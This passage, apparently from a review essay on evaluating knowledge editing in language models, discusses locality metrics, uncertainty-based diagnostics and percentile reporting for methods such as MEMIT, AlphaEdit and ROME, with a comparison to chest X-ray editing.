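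After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the average similarity was 0.84 for MEMIT and 0.83 for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit protected neighbouring facts better on CounterFact's written prompts, with a specificity of 77.2% against MEMIT's 70.1%, but its advantage does not seem to extend to this wider neighbourhood.

The new measure compares hidden states instead of predictions, and a hidden state can change without much effect on the next token. A more serious problem is that a slightly distorted version of "Abel Seyler died in the city of" may still mean the same thing to the model. If so, the answer should change to Tirana, and the measure would count this intended effect of the edit as damage.

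Liu and colleagues solve the first problem by adding a penalty during editing for any KL divergence between the old and new predictions on the distorted inputs. They use it to reduce side effects, but the same KL divergence would also measure output drift. With this penalty, AlphaEdit's specificity on Llama rose from 77.2% to 80.0%, while its success on paraphrases of the edited facts fell from 91.8% to 90.4%. The small loss is consistent with some of the distorted inputs still referring to the edited fact. Measuring drift at several noise levels, and checking at which level the new answer disappears, would help separate the two effects.

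### Related facts that no longer agree

A model's answer can also pass a locality test on a related fact and then contradict itself a few words later. In *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited a Llama model to output that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. Before the edit, the model correctly described his teammate Steph Curry as having played only for the Golden State Warriors. Afterwards, its output had Curry winning championships with the Warriors and, in 2019, with the Toronto Raptors. The edit still received perfect scores for success and locality.

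This is probably because both answers about Curry begin with "The Golden State Warriors". Gu and colleagues note that the standard scores usually depend on the first token of an answer, so a later error doesn't affect them. Reading or scoring the whole answer would have been enough to find this error.

Their own remedy doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. They rephrase a question several times, sample several answers to each version, and measure how much the answers vary, both between repeats of one wording and between wordings. The average of the two is the uncertainty U, and the effect of an edit is

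ΔU = (U_after − U_before) / U_before

On Llama-3-8B with questions from ZsRE, uncertainty rose by 31% after AlphaEdit, 42% after MEMIT and 44% after ROME. It also rose in every other combination of model, method and dataset tested.

As a check that this reflects worse answers, people rated the answers to 20 edited questions and some related ones from 0 to 5.

| Method | Rise in uncertainty | Average rating before | Average rating after |
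|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 35% | 3.75 | 3.32 |
| MEMIT | 43% | 3.77 | 3.08 |
| ROME | 54% | 2.78 | 2.18 |

Ratings fell after editing with each of the three methods, which supports the claim that high locality scores can hide damage. The evidence that a larger rise in uncertainty means more damage is weaker, because ratings fell more after MEMIT than after ROME, even though uncertainty rose more with ROME. The "before" ratings are also hard to explain. If the raters saw the same unedited model's answers to the same questions, the three averages should have been about equal, but ROME's was almost a full point lower, a larger difference than any drop after editing.

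Uncertainty can also rise without any damage to the weights. It rose by 40% on ZsRE with IKE, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt. Some of the rise may come from the conflict between a false new fact and what the model already knows. Conversely, a model that consistently said Curry had played for Toronto would be wrong but have low uncertainty. It therefore makes sense to use ΔU to choose which edits to examine, and then to ask the model about closely related facts directly.

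### Severe changes hidden by an average

A small sample of answers can hide rare damage, just as an average can. If an edit ruins one answer in a hundred, a random sample of 20 has an 18% chance of including a ruined one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 300 answers. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure, in which GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model, describes typical behaviour and can miss rare failures.

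Reporting high percentiles as well as the median, as Nikolić and colleagues did for KL, is a partial remedy. Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, does this for software that edits chest X-rays to show a gradually worsening pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Here the intervention changes a picture, not a trained model, but the same method of measuring side effects applies. A classifier scores every picture for effusion and for 14 other findings, such as pneumonia, fractures and an enlarged heart. The drift for finding k over T editing steps is

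D_k = (1/T) Σ_t |v_k(x_t) − v_k(x_0)|

where x_0 is the original X-ray, x_t is the picture after step t, and v_k is the classifier's probability for the finding. Zhou reports the median and the 90th percentile of the 14 values.

An editor designed only to raise the effusion score had a median drift of 0.46 and a 90th-percentile drift of 0.98. When Zhou limited how far the other scores could move, these fell to 0.20 and 0.33, and the effusion score still rose almost as steadily. The 90th percentile shows much more clearly than the median how badly the first editor affected some of the other findings.

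The exact values are doubtful. A probability can't change by more than 1, so an average change of 0.98 would mean that a finding went from almost certainly absent to almost certainly present, or the reverse, at the very start of a gradual edit. Zhou may have used a different scale for the published figures. The same classifier both guided the edits and measured the drift, so the second editor may have learned to keep the classifier's scores steady while still changing the other findings. Two radiology trainees judged its pictures to be in a more convincing order of severity, but this didn't test whether the other findings had changed. A second, independent classifier would be a better check.

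Even the 90th percentile can miss a single severe change. With 14 findings, it lies between the second and third largest values, so the largest could double without affecting it. Reporting every value is better for a short list of findings or classes. For a long list of prompts, one can report the maximum and read the outputs that changed most, but should compare that maximum with the largest change between two runs of the reference model.

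### Consequences counted as damage

A change outside an edit's target can be correct. An edit that changes the prime minister should also change the answer to who lives at 10 Downing Street. Similarly, if an edit changes Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, the model should also answer that he died in Albania, and that new answer should not count as a side effect.

Zhou discusses the same problem in medicine. An effusion can occur with a partly collapsed lung, so an edited X-ray that shows both may be more realistic than one that shows only the effusion. For Zhou, whether the other findings should change depends on the purpose of the edit. They should change as they would in a patient if the goal is to simulate a disease, but stay the same if it is to test how a diagnostic system responds to an effusion alone, however plausible the change. Zhou's benchmark serves the second purpose and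 counts any change in the 14 findings as drift.

People who edit facts usually want something closer to the first purpose, at least for facts that follow logically from the edit. They can list these facts before making the edit, remove them from the locality set and test whether the edited model gives their new answers. If it is unclear whether an answer should change, they can report its drift separately, without counting it as success or damage.

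Pope and colleagues tested one set of such consequences for each of their ten edits. For the Tirana edit, the model's accuracy was zero before and after the edit. If that edit caused the Albanian theme, it introduced Albania into biographies of American actors without the model learning what followed from Seyler's new place of death.
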